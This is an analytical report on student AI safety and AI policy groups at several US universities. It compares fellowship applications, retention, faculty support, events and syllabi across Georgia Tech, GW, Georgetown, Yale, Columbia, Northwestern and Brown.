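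| from master's students | 34 | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| from doctoral students | 20 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| from non-students | 29 | 38 | 3 | 3 |
| Accepted | 58 | 22 | 68 | 21 |
| undergraduates | 18 | 5 | 38 | 9 |
| non-students | 13 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 39% | 23% | 77% | 78% |
| Attending in person | 28 | 5 | 50 | 11 |
| Attending online | 30 | 17 | 18 | 10 |

The policy fellowship received 39% of applications in the autumn and 23% in the spring, or 34% over the year. Its share of places was steadier, at 28% in the autumn and 24% in the spring, or 25% over the year. The two shares differed in the autumn because the organisers accepted 39% of technical applicants but only 23% of policy applicants. Had they accepted both at the technical rate, the policy fellowship would have had about 36 members instead of 22. The organisers say that they were short of capacity that term and missed several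 great applicants, but they do not say whether policy facilitators were scarcer than technical ones.

The new policy fellowship does not seem to have drawn people away from the technical one. Technical applications rose from just over 160 in 2024–25 to 238, though some people may have applied twice. The group accepted 126 technical fellows, at the top of the previous year's range, as well as 43 policy fellows.

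In the autumn, four in ten policy applicants were not students, compared with two in ten technical applicants. Only a fifth of policy applicants were undergraduates. Nearly as many master's students chose policy (29) as technical work (34), while undergraduates chose technical work by more than three to one.

Policy applications fell by 71% between autumn and spring, and technical ones by 41%. Policy applications from non-students dropped from 38 to three and those from master's students from 29 to seven, while those from undergraduates fell only from 19 to 15. The organisers do not explain the fall. Much of it could be due to an announcement that reached professionals only in the autumn, or to a backlog of people who had been waiting for a policy fellowship. Either way, policy's 23% share of applications in the spring is probably a better guide to demand on campus than its autumn share.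 Among students alone, policy's share was 32% in the autumn and 22% in the spring.

The policy fellows were also more likely to attend online. In the autumn, 17 of the 22 did so, compared with about half of the technical fellows. Only nine of the 22 were non-students, so at least eight of the online policy fellows were students. Some of them may have been enrolled in Georgia Tech's very large online master's degree in computer science, though the group does not say which programmes its fellows were in. Members of the group had spoken on an AI ethics panel at that degree's annual conference. By the spring, about half of the policy fellows attended in person, compared with almost three-quarters of the technical fellows.

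When the group added governance work, much of its first audience came from off campus. This increased participation, but a professional who joins online from another city will not become the group's policy lead the following year.

### Why the policy fellows stayed

The organisers roughly estimated retention at 85% in policy cohorts and 50% in technical ones. If those rates held for everyone accepted, about 37 policy fellows and 63 technical fellows finished, so policy had a quarter of the places but 37% of the finishers.

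The gap is nearly as wide as the one at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, when 93% of governance fellows and 46% of technical fellows stayed. Georgia Tech's governance programme had 43 people, compared with 15 at Harvard and MIT, so it is harder to attribute the result to a few enthusiasts who already knew the organisers.

Online attendance is the easiest explanation to rule out for the technical fellowship's lower retention. Over the year, 63% of policy fellows attended online, compared with 38% of technical fellows, so any harm from meeting online should have affected the policy cohorts more, although the organisers say it is easier to keep people engaged in person and now favour in-person cohorts. Even if all 48 online technical fellows had dropped out, the 63 who finished would be 81% of the 78 who attended in person, which is still below the policy retention rate.

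The mix of students does not explain it either. A year earlier the organisers had called graduate students less flaky than undergraduates, and undergraduates held 44% of technical places but only 33% of policy places. If, again as a worst case, every technical undergraduate left, then 63 of the 70 other technical fellows (90%) stayed. At those rates, the policy cohorts would have kept only 61% of their members. The same calculation for non-students, assuming none of them left, gives 59%.

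Selection by the organisers is a more likely explanation for the gap in retention. In the autumn they were much more selective with policy applicants than with technical ones, but in the spring they accepted the two groups at nearly the same rate (78% and 77%). If selectivity kept the policy cohorts together, the gap should have shrunk or vanished in the spring. The organisers could easily check this, but outsiders cannot, because the published figures give only one retention rate per fellowship for the whole year.

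Cohort size is harder to assess as a cause of the retention gap. The organisers think cohorts work best with five or six people but often get too small, so they suggest starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people and policy cohorts with six to eight. These sizes follow from the retention rates, since half of 10 to 12 is five or six and 85% of six to eight is about five to seven. The difference in recommended size therefore results from the gap in retention and cannot be evidence for its cause. The organisers do not give the actual starting sizes for 2025–26. If other groups follow the advice, technical cohorts will always start larger, and it will be almost impossible to separate the effect of size from the effect of subject.

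The remaining explanation is that the syllabus was too hard, which the organisers seem to suspect. Fellows often did not do the readings, and the organisers intend to spend less time on technical problems and papers. Their more advanced study groups, which were based on ARENA and offered mentoring to anyone who asked, also suggest this. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the group, and the organisers have dropped the format because they concluded that a demanding curriculum needs close contact. However, some of those who left may have been keener on AI than on safety, a kind of recruit that an organiser at Harvard and MIT had described, and such people would pick a technical fellowship. Georgia Tech's group has published nothing on why people applied, so it is unclear from the figures whether the syllabus was too hard or the fellows were never very interested.

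Next year's planned changes might help a little. The organisers are considering longer sessions with the reading done in the room, and they are adding a coffee-shop outing for each cohort between the second and third meetings. If they make these changes in both fellowships but rewrite only the technical syllabus, the policy cohorts will serve as a rough comparison. If the gap between the two fellowships then closed, that would suggest the old syllabus had contributed to it.

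### Recruiting professors

A shortage of mentors had kept most members out of research. No professors were actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR, which the group had helped to build, filled up quickly. In April 2025 the organisers tried having Georgia Tech professors act as mentors even if safety was not their field, while experienced organisers managed the projects day to day. Over 30 students responded, and six projects ran that summer.

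The following year the organisers met individually with about eight new professors. These meetings led to several projects, including one with Goodfire, an interpretability company, and one on the inner workings of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The group also got a free conference room through these meetings. More than six faculty members promised to contribute to an AI safety research centre at the university, and the dean of the College of Computing gave the plan the go-ahead. The promises were verbal, and the group mentions no budget or opening date.

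Tom Conte, the computing college's associate dean for research, told the university's news service that the group had put Georgia Tech at the forefront of the debate about whether companies are developing AI responsibly. Glenn Matlin, a computer science doctoral student and member of the group, treats it as a kind of third lab and recruits undergraduates from it for his own projects.

Almost all of this faculty help has gone to technical work. The projects the organisers name are about interpretability, the dean who approved the centre runs the computing college, and the 13 conference papers that members published in two years include work on AI security and algorithmic transparency. Professors took part in earlier governance work, including the crisis simulation and the federal comments, but the group has reported no governance project with a faculty mentor since. The research centre could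 change that if public policy faculty joined it, but because the computing college was its first backer, it seems likelier to add supervisors for technical students, who already have the most.

Even on the technical side, the organisers still complain that too few faculty work on AI safety, and that fellows who do not join the organising team have no obvious next step. They tried forming teams and mentoring six projects themselves, and expect two to be publishable, both much later than planned. They also had fellows read through SPAR's projects, propose follow-ups and try one- or two-week research sprints, with help finding outside mentors, but no fellow carried on independently afterwards.

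### Washington, jobs and a new syllabus

In 2025–26 the group sent promising members on two trips: a policy trip to Washington, which it helped to organise, and a trip to Berkeley for ControlConf, a conference on keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. Half the trips were for governance, though about a quarter of the group's fellows were in policy. The trips fit the organisers' advice to spend most of their time on a few exceptional people. The Washington trip also made up for Atlanta's distance from federal officials and most of the think tanks.

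Georgia Tech already works with the state government in Atlanta. In January 2025, faculty members took part in a workshop on AI for lawmakers at the State Capitol, which covered energy, manufacturing, education and cybersecurity (Georgia Tech, 2025). The student group had no stated role in the workshop. But its list of places where members found work or fellowships in 2025–26 includes the Georgia House of Representatives, the American Enterprise Institute (a Washington think tank), and two policy fellowships, IAPS and Horizon. The rest of the list is mostly technical. The list doesn't show how many people went to each employer, so it is unclear how many of the 15 or more placements were in policy.

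The two fellowships only loosely predict what people go on to do, as Mahajan's career shows. He directed the crisis simulation and helped lead the group through its first year of governance work, and is now chief of staff at METR, which does technical research. The organisers say he joined the team within a week of a dinner with Yixiong, not through a policy programme.

For 2026–27 the organisers are changing the curriculum to spend more time on strategy and the reasons for worrying about AI, and less on technical problems and papers. They want speakers to make the same shift, because audiences found talks on a single technical paper narrow and hard to follow. This will bring the technical fellowship closer to the policy one, and students who would never have applied for a policy course may encounter some questions that used to belong to governance, such as how fast AI might advance and who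 will control it.

The organisers are also giving priority to in-person cohorts, which could hurt the policy fellowship because it has depended on online participants. In 2025–26, 78 technical fellows and 16 policy fellows attended in person. Unless the group finds more policy students in Atlanta, governance's share of places would fall from a quarter to about a sixth.

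## George Washington and Georgetown, in Washington

The groups at Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech started with alignment and took up governance later, but two student groups in Washington started with policy. A final-year student at George Washington University (GW) launched the AI Policy Accelerator in the spring of 2026. The Georgetown AI Association has run an eight-week policy fellowship, and neither group advertises a technical one.

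Nearly all the evidence about the Accelerator comes from its founder, who ran it for one semester and then graduated. He is more critical of his group than most organisers are of theirs, but nobody else has checked his figures.

### Why GW got a policy group

GW has around 12,000 undergraduates and 15,000 graduate students, and its campus is three blocks from the White House. Many students come to study political science and international affairs, and many go on to work in government offices. In the founder's experience, they were curious about AI policy but poorly informed. Some treated AI mainly as a way to cheat on coursework or improve a LinkedIn profile. Others asked serious questions about regulation or jobs but still behaved as if the technology would change little. By his account, no student group at GW covered AI or AI policy.

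His other reason was a shortage of officials who understand AI. He took the argument from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps technical people find government jobs. Agencies have to make policy for new technologies but struggle to recruit people with the right knowledge, while scientists who want to work in government lack the mentors and contacts to get there.

The founder believes AI could cause human extinction, produce new biological weapons or help someone establish a lasting dictatorship. He is much less sure which policies would prevent these outcomes, and suspects that pausing AI development would do more harm than good. So he based the club on the weaker claim that principled and well-informed officials are more likely to adopt the right policies, whatever those are. People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy can accept that claim.

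The founder's background was also in policy. He came to GW in 2023 intending to study political science, took BlueDot Impact's governance course, and spent the summer of 2025 designing public workshops on AI safety and policy for a small nonprofit. He switched his degree to mathematics but still considers himself a policy person who would be out of his depth teaching technical subjects. With only one founder on one campus, it is impossible to tell how much of the group's direction came from him rather than from the students around him.

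### Inside a foreign policy club

The Accelerator is part of the GW chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national network of student chapters for people interested in foreign policy and national security. According to the society's *Who We Are*, a Princeton professor, a member of the American Enterprise Institute and a businessman founded the society in 2010 because they traced the failures of American foreign, economic and security policy to the universities. The Accelerator's founder had attended the GW chapter's events since his first year, and says it is the largest international affairs group on campus. In late 2025 he asked the chapter's president, a friend, whether he could run the new group as part of the chapter.

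His reasons were mostly practical. A new club has to register with the student government, get its posters approved and find an audience. The chapter already had official status, social media accounts, outside partners and some money. In return, it gained a committed organiser and more events. The founder recommends this arrangement to organisers elsewhere, even when the host club has nothing to do with AI. Pathfinder paid most of the remaining costs.

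The host also influenced who heard about the group. The chapter advertised the Accelerator through its Instagram account, group chat and newsletter, which reached students who already followed foreign policy. Mailings to mathematics and computer science classes had similarly brought technical members to the Harvard and MIT groups.

The Accelerator is non-partisan, and its founder planned to follow any Democratic speaker with a Republican one, and vice versa. The Society, by contrast, promotes the view that the United States should lead in world affairs. The Accelerator's only guest lecturer on policy that spring came from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. One semester is too short to judge the balance of speakers, but the group will probably have to look beyond its host's contacts to maintain it.

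Members did not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction, or that very powerful systems would arrive soon or at all. The founder reasoned that few students accept the strongest claims about AI safety, while many accept milder ones, such as that AI is already alarmingly powerful or that government needs more competent people to oversee it. He hoped some would come to worry about the larger risks as they learned more. The Accelerator drew people in with careers, whereas the Harvard and MIT organisers had used technical puzzles.

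### One semester of events

The founder began recruiting in late January 2026, and the main programme started about a month later. He estimates that this lost the group a third of the available time, and he thinks some students who would have joined had already committed to other activities by then. About five others became organisers, and they met for an hour and a half every Sunday.

General meetings included an introduction to AI policy and a session on the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. There were three speaker events. In February, Abigail Hoskin of the Horizon Institute gave careers advice. In April, two speakers from TechCongress, which places technical people in congressional offices, also gave careers advice. The next day, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute lectured on who should govern AI, covering data centres, monitoring models and chips, and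 using AI to forecast the economic effects of state laws.

The visit the founder least expected to arrange was to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the government's AI testing centre and publishes a framework for managing AI risks. A friend of a friend who worked there helped arrange a three-hour tour. The students saw a laboratory that uses AI in materials science and talked for 45 minutes with one of the framework's main authors. Students in other cities would have needed a travel budget for the visit.

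The most demanding programme was a writing fellowship. Fellows agreed to attend eight weekly 90-minute workshops and write a policy memo good enough for a think tank to publish. The founder lectured for the first couple of weeks, after which the fellows were to research on their own and bring in drafts for comment. Twelve people signed up and five finished. A sixth said she would complete her memo over the summer. Of the two memos the founder liked best, one argued for lifting San Francisco's ban on setting rents with AI, and the other proposed using language models to reduce forecasting failures in American intelligence.

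Completion was therefore 42%, against estimated retention of 85% in Georgia Tech's policy cohorts and 93% in the small governance fellowships at Harvard and MIT. The measures differ, since finishing a memo is harder than continuing to attend. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that governance programmes keep people simply because of their subject. The high retention figures come from discussion groups. At GW, fellows often missed workshops or came without having done the work, and most put off their memos until late in the semester.

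The founder blames either his own leadership or a goal that was too ambitious for students with full timetables. Georgia Tech's experience favours the second explanation. The students who wrote its federal comments worked on a shared text, with a fixed deadline and a reader waiting for it, and finished in about three weeks. Each GW fellow had a semester, but had to choose a topic and write alone.

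At the start of the semester, the founder privately wrote down four goals. The results are his own counts.

| | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active members | At least 20 | About 12 regulars; about 50 people came at least once |
| Major events | At least 4 | 5 |
| Members with technology policy or think tank jobs | At least 4 | 3, with 3 more waiting for an answer |
| Members with published research papers | At least 5 | 5 |

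The five members with published papers are probably the five who finished the writing fellowship. Their memos appeared on the Accelerator's own Substack, which is a much easier standard to meet than acceptance by a journal or think tank. The founder also counts the April student conference as one of the five events, although a team from several universities organised it.

In an exit survey, participants rated the group 8.7 out of 10 overall, 8.3 for learning about AI policy and 7.1 for help with their careers. The organizer points out that people who tried the group and disliked it would not have answered. He is confident that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or policy that they would not otherwise have pursued, but admits that talented members might have succeeded without him.

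The main burden of running the group was the organisers' time, as the semester's spending was in the low thousands of dollars. The founder worked about 15 hours a week on the group, more than on any single class, and the other organisers about five hours each. Together they spent around 40 hours a week on a group with a dozen regular members, some of whom were probably the organisers themselves. The founder would now replace the writing fellowship with a reading group and give individual help to anyone who wants to write a memo. If his successors agree, GW will switch to the format that most other groups started with.

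### Policy without the technology

Most of the memos were on what the founder calls mundane subjects, such as deepfakes, mental health chatbots and using AI to raise economic growth. He does not object to these topics, but thinks they miss what matters most. If he ran the group again, he would focus much more on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the risk of extinction. Members could still disagree, but they would have to know the arguments.

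His open-door policy probably explains much of this. Students who arrive with no view on catastrophic risk and choose their own topics will mostly write about the AI issues they already read about in the news. Harvard's policy fellowship is also open to newcomers, but its syllabus spends part of the first two weeks on why AI might be dangerous, so participants can hardly avoid hearing the argument, even if they reject it.

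The founder also complained that members learned too little about the technology. He thought that by the end of the semester, most could not have explained what a token, a transformer or a GPU was, what reinforcement learning from human feedback meant, or how training differs from test-time compute. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, the transformer is the network design behind most such models, and GPUs are the chips that run them. Developers use computing power once to train a model, and test-time compute is the computing power used each time the model answers a question.

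Not knowing this vocabulary can lead to bad policy. Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer might improve a smaller model by letting it work longer on each answer, without crossing the threshold. Someone who does not know the difference between training and test-time compute cannot see this gap in the law or suggest how to close it. The founder adds that experts notice when a job applicant does not understand the subject and stop taking the applicant seriously.

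He had deliberately kept the programme accessible because students without a technical background often assume that AI policy is closed to them. He still thinks this was right, but he wants those students to learn the technical basics quickly and is unsure how to arrange it. He could not teach them well himself, and suggests more joint events with GW's computer scientists or outside organisations. The founder at the University of Southern California had the reverse problem. Groups with both technical and policy organisers, like Harvard's, can ask the technical organisers to teach the first two weeks.

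### Professors at GW

GW had people who could have taught technical AI safety. Shi Feng, a computer scientist, runs a technical AI safety lab there for graduate students. The university also has a Trustworthy AI initiative, which presented student research at a reception it held in December 2024 for the U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium, a NIST body with more than 290 member organisations (GW TAI, 2025). If faculty strengths determined what student groups worked on, GW could easily have had a technical group.

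GW also had policy teachers. Jeffrey Ding, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, teaches a course on AI and great power relations, and Daniel Egel-Weiss teaches one on AI and biometrics policy that draws on his experience lobbying state governments. The founder reports that their courses and Feng's all fill up early, and concludes that GW students want more teaching on AI policy than they can get. But Feng works on the technical side, so his full course is also evidence of unmet demand for technical safety courses.

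The faculty therefore could have supported either kind of group, and the choice depended on the founder and the club he knew. He emailed dozens of professors and administrators asking for support or publicity, but names none who then took part in the programme. Even the NIST tour came through a personal contact, although the university's initiative had hosted NIST's consortium little more than a year earlier. Faculty may matter more once a group exists. At Georgia Tech, professors got involved after the students had built the group, and they mostly helped with the technical projects.

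### Georgetown's association and its institutes

The Georgetown AI Association is a group of students and alumni who want policies that reduce the risks from advanced AI. It states its purpose more directly than the Accelerator does. The dangers it lists include systems that fail in critical uses and malicious people who use AI to mount cyberattacks, spread disinformation or develop biological weapons, but it does not mention extinction. It expects many of its policy fellows to go on to research or internships in the field. It also offers talks, socials and individual careers advice. Some of the advice is for students interested in technical research.

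The Association did not run its policy fellowship in autumn 2025 but planned to bring it back in spring 2026. It gave no reason for the break. Small student groups often struggle to replace organisers who graduate, and that may have happened here.

Effective Altruism Georgetown had earlier tried to teach both subjects. Its *Georgetown EA Fall 2022 Intro to AI Reading Group* describes a syllabus that introduced AI, its existential risks and ways to learn technical skills. The organisers wanted to prepare both policy students and technically minded ones for work in the field. They did not mention the Association, and it is unclear whether the two groups shared any members.

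The Association lists employers where members have worked, including the State Department, the Treasury, the Senate, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain. The list doesn't include members' names, dates or numbers. *Student Analyst Spotlight*, a profile published by the Beeck Center, a Georgetown centre for social impact, gives more detail about one member, Carolina Oxenstierna. She was an undergraduate in the School of Foreign Service, took classes on national AI policy and international governance, and joined the Association when it was still called the Responsible AI Network.

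As a student, Oxenstierna helped the Beeck Center organise one of a series of discussions on how government should use, buy and recruit for AI. She also interned on AI policy in the White House's science and technology office. A few months after graduating in May 2025, she was a research fellow at GovAI, working on cooperation between the United States and China on AI security. The profile naturally emphasises the Beeck Center's part in this. She said that her classes and the Association had already led her to study what governments should do about AI, and that the centre introduced her to how governments use it themselves.

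The centre ran those discussions with Georgetown's law school and with CSET, the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many of the university's paid posts in this area are closed to undergraduates. In autumn 2026 CSET advertised three research assistant jobs for Georgetown students, and all three were open only to master's students. One covered military teams of people and machines, another a project called ATLAS, and the third space debris. CSET also bars Georgetown students from its summer internship and directs them to its student jobs instead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies online information, likewise limited its *Student Assistant (Research)* post to law and master's students.

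Talks and discussion groups are easier for undergraduates to join. The Center for Digital Ethics' *AI Policy, Technology, and Public Service* describes a February 2025 event where Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, came to discuss AI policy and public service. In spring 2026 the public policy school's visiting fellows, from IBM and two Washington think tanks, led small discussion groups on AI governance, the power of data and the trade-offs in regulation for students from across the university. They also took students to visit public and private organisations. The McCourt School's *TPP Visiting Fellows Bring Cross-Sector Expertise to Advance Responsible Tech* also invited students to join the teams that planned these events.

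Other events were further from the Association's concerns, such as a panel and a roundtable in March 2026 on AI and democracy, which covered international organisations, trust and misinformation, according to the Georgetown Democracy Initiative's *AIDC and GDI Host Events to Address AI’s Intersections with Democracy* (2026). As at Harvard, a student could attend university events on AI all year and hear little about catastrophic risk.

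Because Georgetown has so many institutes, the Association, unlike the founder at GW, does not have to find its own officials and analysts. If the fellowship runs, the Association is still one of the few places at Georgetown that offers a regular introduction to the risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also gave $239,061 to the university, not the student group, for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy.

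The groups also face some competition for members. A Georgetown undergraduate studying computer science and ethics founded a separate research chapter with two outside organisations, YPA and Encode, according to Georgetown Tech & Society's *Joel Piels*.

### The April conference and the rest of the area

Thirty-five students from universities along the East Coast met in Washington for a conference on AI policy from 9 to 12 April 2026. Speakers came from four think tanks: RAND, the Institute for Progress, the Center for a New American Security and the Foundation for American Innovation. Workshops and informal meals were meant to help students get into policy work in the city.

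Eight students from universities around the country organised the conference. The Accelerator's founder was one of them, and he gives most of the credit to Tristan Williams of Georgetown and Jeremy Kintana of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The group began planning almost immediately after a Pathfinder retreat in January, where many of them had met. The founder had argued against holding the conference that spring because he doubted they could arrange dozens of guests and a budget of thousands of dollars in under three months. He now considers it very successful and says that most participants and guests reported a good experience. His main contributions were helping to find the venue and bringing five GW students.

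Those five equalled about 40% of the Accelerator's regular attendance. A long weekend is easier to fit around a degree than eight weeks of workshops and research, and the organisers could spread the work across several campuses. The conference also let students meet Washington professionals in person, which is hard to arrange at a weekly meeting in Boston or Atlanta. The Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech groups made the trip for similar reasons.

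Other universities in the area have gained far less from their location. George Mason University's Artificial Intelligence Club, in the Virginia suburbs, lists 369 members and 30 events, but it is a general club for students interested in AI. Its membership is seven times the number of people who attended at least one Accelerator event, though joining a list takes less effort than attending a meeting. It is unclear whether the University of Maryland or American University has a group of either kind.

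### Are government careers too slow?

The founder's biggest doubt about his group is whether it can have an effect soon enough. A government career may take a decade or more to build, while AI changes within months or weeks. Training students now would make sense if superintelligence were 15 years away, but he suspects it may be only two or three. In that case, a graduate who joined an agency in 2026 would still be a junior employee when the most important decisions were made. He also expects only a few participants to work in AI policy, and he is unsure whether those who do will have much authority.

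The founder replies that powerful AI may take longer to arrive than he thinks, and that a few people in the right jobs at the right moment can make a large difference. As an example of the second point, he cites Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which failed in the summer of 2025. About a dozen AI safety activists opposed it, and the founder thinks they may have tipped a close contest, though he concedes that nobody can know.

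Senators removed the moratorium from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, and state officials from both parties had also objected to it. The activists may have mattered earlier, while a compromise was still possible. But even if they were decisive, the example supports a different kind of student group, because they influenced the law by campaigning, which does not take a decade in government to learn. The Accelerator prepares students for government jobs and avoids promoting any agenda, so it would not train them to campaign.

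Oxenstierna's career is better evidence against the worry, because she worked in the White House as an undergraduate and was researching AI security within months of graduating. Students can enter the field quickly, but interns and new researchers rarely make decisions, and the founder's concern is how long it takes to reach a decision-making position.

Horizon and TechCongress, which supplied two of the Accelerator's three speaker events, offer faster routes into government. They place people with technical knowledge directly in government or congressional offices, so they do not have to start at the bottom. These are the jobs most of the group's members were least prepared for. More technical teaching would therefore also help with the slowness of careers, which the founder treats as a separate problem from the lack of such teaching.

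His hopes for the group also depend on having enough time. He wrote that the semester's work would prove worthwhile if the Accelerator survived and grew after he left, but probably not if the group shut down soon after. Three of the main organisers left in the spring. He had chosen a successor and planned to spend the summer preparing her for the start of term in August. But if superintelligence arrives in two or three years, most of the students she recruits will still be at university or in their first jobs.

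## Yale, Columbia, Northwestern and Brown

The founder at George Washington knew of no safety group at his university, so he didn't have to decide whether governance belonged inside one. Yale, Columbia, Northwestern and Brown all have safety groups, and students at all four also teach each other AI policy. Yale students do this in a separate policy club, while at the other three the group that teaches alignment also covers governance.

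### Three clubs at Yale

Yale has three AI clubs with similar names. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association runs hackathons and technical projects. Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment deals with the long-term risks of AI, and the Yale Artificial Intelligence Policy Initiative deals with ethics and governance. The Yale Daily News article *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* gives figures for all three. It is undated, but the events it mentions and the students' graduation years place it in autumn 2025.

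The Association had about 400 students on its mailing list and, judging by replies to its event invitations, 100 active members. The policy club had more than 200 subscribers and had admitted over 40 people to its Turing Fellowship, a six-week course in AI policy. The alignment club had admitted 25 of a much larger number of applicants to an eight-week fellowship on safety and catastrophic risk.

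Students founded the policy club in 2023, about a year before the alignment club, so it did not split from the alignment club. Yejun Yun, one of the alignment club's founders, is in the class of 2028 and would normally have arrived at Yale in autumn 2024. It is less certain whether the policy club split from the Association, which existed in some form before new leaders rebuilt it in 2025. The newspaper does not say when the Association began, but nothing in the reporting connects it with the start of the policy club.

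The policy club also had a different purpose from the start. According to Yale Daily News' *Yale confronts AI with new classes, varied policies and an ethics focus* (2025), the club's founders wanted to evaluate the legal, political and social effects of AI, and the club was among the earliest advocates at Yale for combining AI development with ethical reflection. Sydney Simpson, its president in autumn 2025, said the club aimed to bring students, especially those without technical backgrounds, into conversations about regulation and AI's effects on society. It held brunches every two weeks on subjects from federal regulation to newly released models.

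More Yale students were therefore taking a policy fellowship than a safety fellowship, the reverse of Georgia Tech that term. This does not show that policy was more popular at Yale, since the alignment club turned many people away and neither club's application figures are public. The policy course was also shorter, with 40 people for six weeks, or 240 person-weeks, compared with 200 for the alignment club.

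Yale's professional schools had already given students reasons to care about AI policy. The Jackson School of Global Affairs has had a programme on AI and national power since 2021, paid for by a $15.3 million gift from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. The Law School has a student group on the legal implications of new technologies, and students at the School of Management started an association on the business uses of AI.

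Graduate students also helped Connecticut legislators draft rules on AI through the management school's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, whose student team included members of the Schmidt programme. The students spent several weeks one January, probably in 2025, surveying existing AI regulation and writing recommendations for the state, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Jackson school of global affairs*. This is closer to lawmaking than anything the undergraduate clubs report.

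### Four sections at Columbia

The Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) has an introductory reading group with a technical track and a policy track, and students may take both. Each track lasts eight weeks, with a weekly two-hour meeting and meal. The technical track expects some knowledge of neural networks and reinforcement learning, while the policy track has no prerequisites. CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship* advertises the policy track with the same four questions that Harvard's group used in spring 2025.

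In one term the club ran two technical and two policy sections, and each facilitator adapted the curriculum to their own strengths. Emilio Barkett, a master's student in media studies and sociology, ran his policy section as a graduate survey course. He did not date the section, but it very probably ran in autumn 2025. On his home page he mentions leading about 25 policy fellows and a research job he had done that summer. His *CV* gives June 2025 as the start of that job, and CAIAC's *News* gives 22 September as the start of the club's autumn fellowships.

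Barkett asked his fellows to turn the week's readings into a proposal for an empirical or conceptual paper. An empirical proposal needed a research question, two or three paragraphs on methods, a prediction, and a few sentences on why the study would matter. For a conceptual proposal, a fellow could combine ideas from several papers into a more general theory, criticise an idea and offer a better one, or develop a rival theory. The further reading for one session consisted of AI strategies from 18 countries and the African Union. A fellow might have proposed, for example, to compare how often richer and poorer countries mention catastrophic risk in these documents, and predicted the result before counting.

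The club normally promises policy fellows no work outside the meetings, so Barkett's section was probably more demanding than usual. It also had 25 people, several times the size that Georgia Tech's organisers recommend, so it would have had to rely more on written work unless Barkett divided it. He did not report how many fellows finished their proposals or did the research afterwards.

Barkett wanted to prepare people for research fellowships such as MATS, ERA and Pivotal, which he described as the usual way into companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He said alumni of the club had gone on to Redwood Research, MATS and CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. He did not mention government departments or think tanks. The founder at George Washington wanted to produce well-informed officials, so the two policy programmes, a few months apart, were preparing students for quite different jobs.

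Barkett's time in the club shows how a policy student can benefit from having researchers nearby. He joined as a policy fellow in January 2025. In March he began leading four undergraduates in a club project on truth-bias in language models, which is their tendency to accept statements as true. They had a paper at a machine learning workshop that July, and a couple of months later he was teaching the policy fellowship. He did all of this within the club, but he had already worked as a data scientist, so few policy fellows could expect to move as fast.

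The technical fellows saw less of the other subject, governance. According to notes by a participant, pranmod01, the first seven weeks of the autumn 2025 technical fellowship covered learning from human feedback, misgeneralisation, forecasts and risk scenarios, interpretability, control, the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, and evaluations. None of those weeks was about law or government. A Columbia student who wants to study both subjects has to take both courses, which together require 32 hours of meetings.

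After the introductory stage, the club offers more to technical students. CAIAC's *Advanced Technical Fellowship* is mainly for people who have finished the introductory technical course. It meets for an hour and a half each week and requires fluency in Python and about three hours of independent work. The 2026 summer programme was a paper club on safety research, interpretability and alignment science. Policy fellows can join the research groups, but the club does not seem to run an advanced policy course.

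The club's talks were more balanced. Its news log listed five talks and panels for members in 2025, not counting trips to other groups' events. Two were technical, two were about AI policy or governance research, and in the fifth a Columbia professor discussed how the press covers AI safety.

Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs could supply more policy students. In spring 2025 it offered a course on AI for policymakers, which moved to a larger room after the first lecture to fit everyone who had attended, according to Parikh in *AI A Survey for Policymakers*. The club also advertised outside computer science. *Job Opportunity*, from Columbia's Center for Science and Society, invited undergraduates and graduate students from Columbia and Barnard College to apply for the autumn policy fellowship.

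### Governance in the name at Northwestern

The group at Northwestern seems to have started as the Northwestern University AI Safety Club, with a weekly meeting to read and discuss a paper on AI safety. Its members now call it AI Safety & Governance at NU, and it runs technical and governance fellowships in different terms or at the same time.

AI Safety & Governance at NU ran a six-week technical fellowship in spring 2025. The group took most of the material from BlueDot Impact's course and wanted to prepare fellows to apply for research and engineering internships, according to *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*. The winter 2026 governance fellowship had different facilitators, and its organisers assembled their own curriculum from recent legislation and current political and ethical debates. Neither fellowship required any background.

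The organisers advertised the governance course as six weeks long, but their dates allowed for only four or five meetings. The spring 2025 notice has the same six-week wording, so they may have forgotten to change it. They also listed six topics, so some meetings must have covered more than one.

Northwestern already had a student group for the social effects of technology, the Responsible AI Student Organization, which grew out of a university lab on technology, race, ethics and equity in education in 2020 (The Daily Northwestern, 2023). In autumn 2023 it was discussing joint work with a new club for technical research and startups, whose founders hoped to represent students in setting the university's AI policy. This mixture of clubs was similar to Yale's, but Northwestern's safety group still took up governance. Its organisers may have had in mind the governance of severe risks, which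 a club about technology and equity might not cover.

### What the policy courses teach

BAIST, the safety group at Brown, runs a technical programme and a policy programme in parallel, as the groups at Harvard and Columbia do. Its policy syllabus changed substantially within a year.

BAIST's autumn 2025 fellowship began with a foundations session, followed by an introduction to machine learning and an overview of the risks from advanced AI. Later sessions covered safety standards, the tools available to policymakers, compute governance, regulation in the United States and abroad, and finally other proposals and careers. The aim was to prepare fellows to start careers in AI safety, with an emphasis on preventing catastrophes.

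For spring 2026 the organisers kept the foundations session but removed the separate sessions on machine learning and risks. Fellows then studied governance frameworks, audits and evaluations, compute governance, American policy, the EU and China, and the involvement of the Middle East and North Africa in AI. The organisers set aside one session for a guest topic chosen by someone named Jimmy, and the last session was on current work in AI safety. They now emphasised geopolitics alongside safety, and hoped to help fellows think critically and prepare for careers in general. They warned that the syllabus was still under construction, so some of this may have changed during the term.

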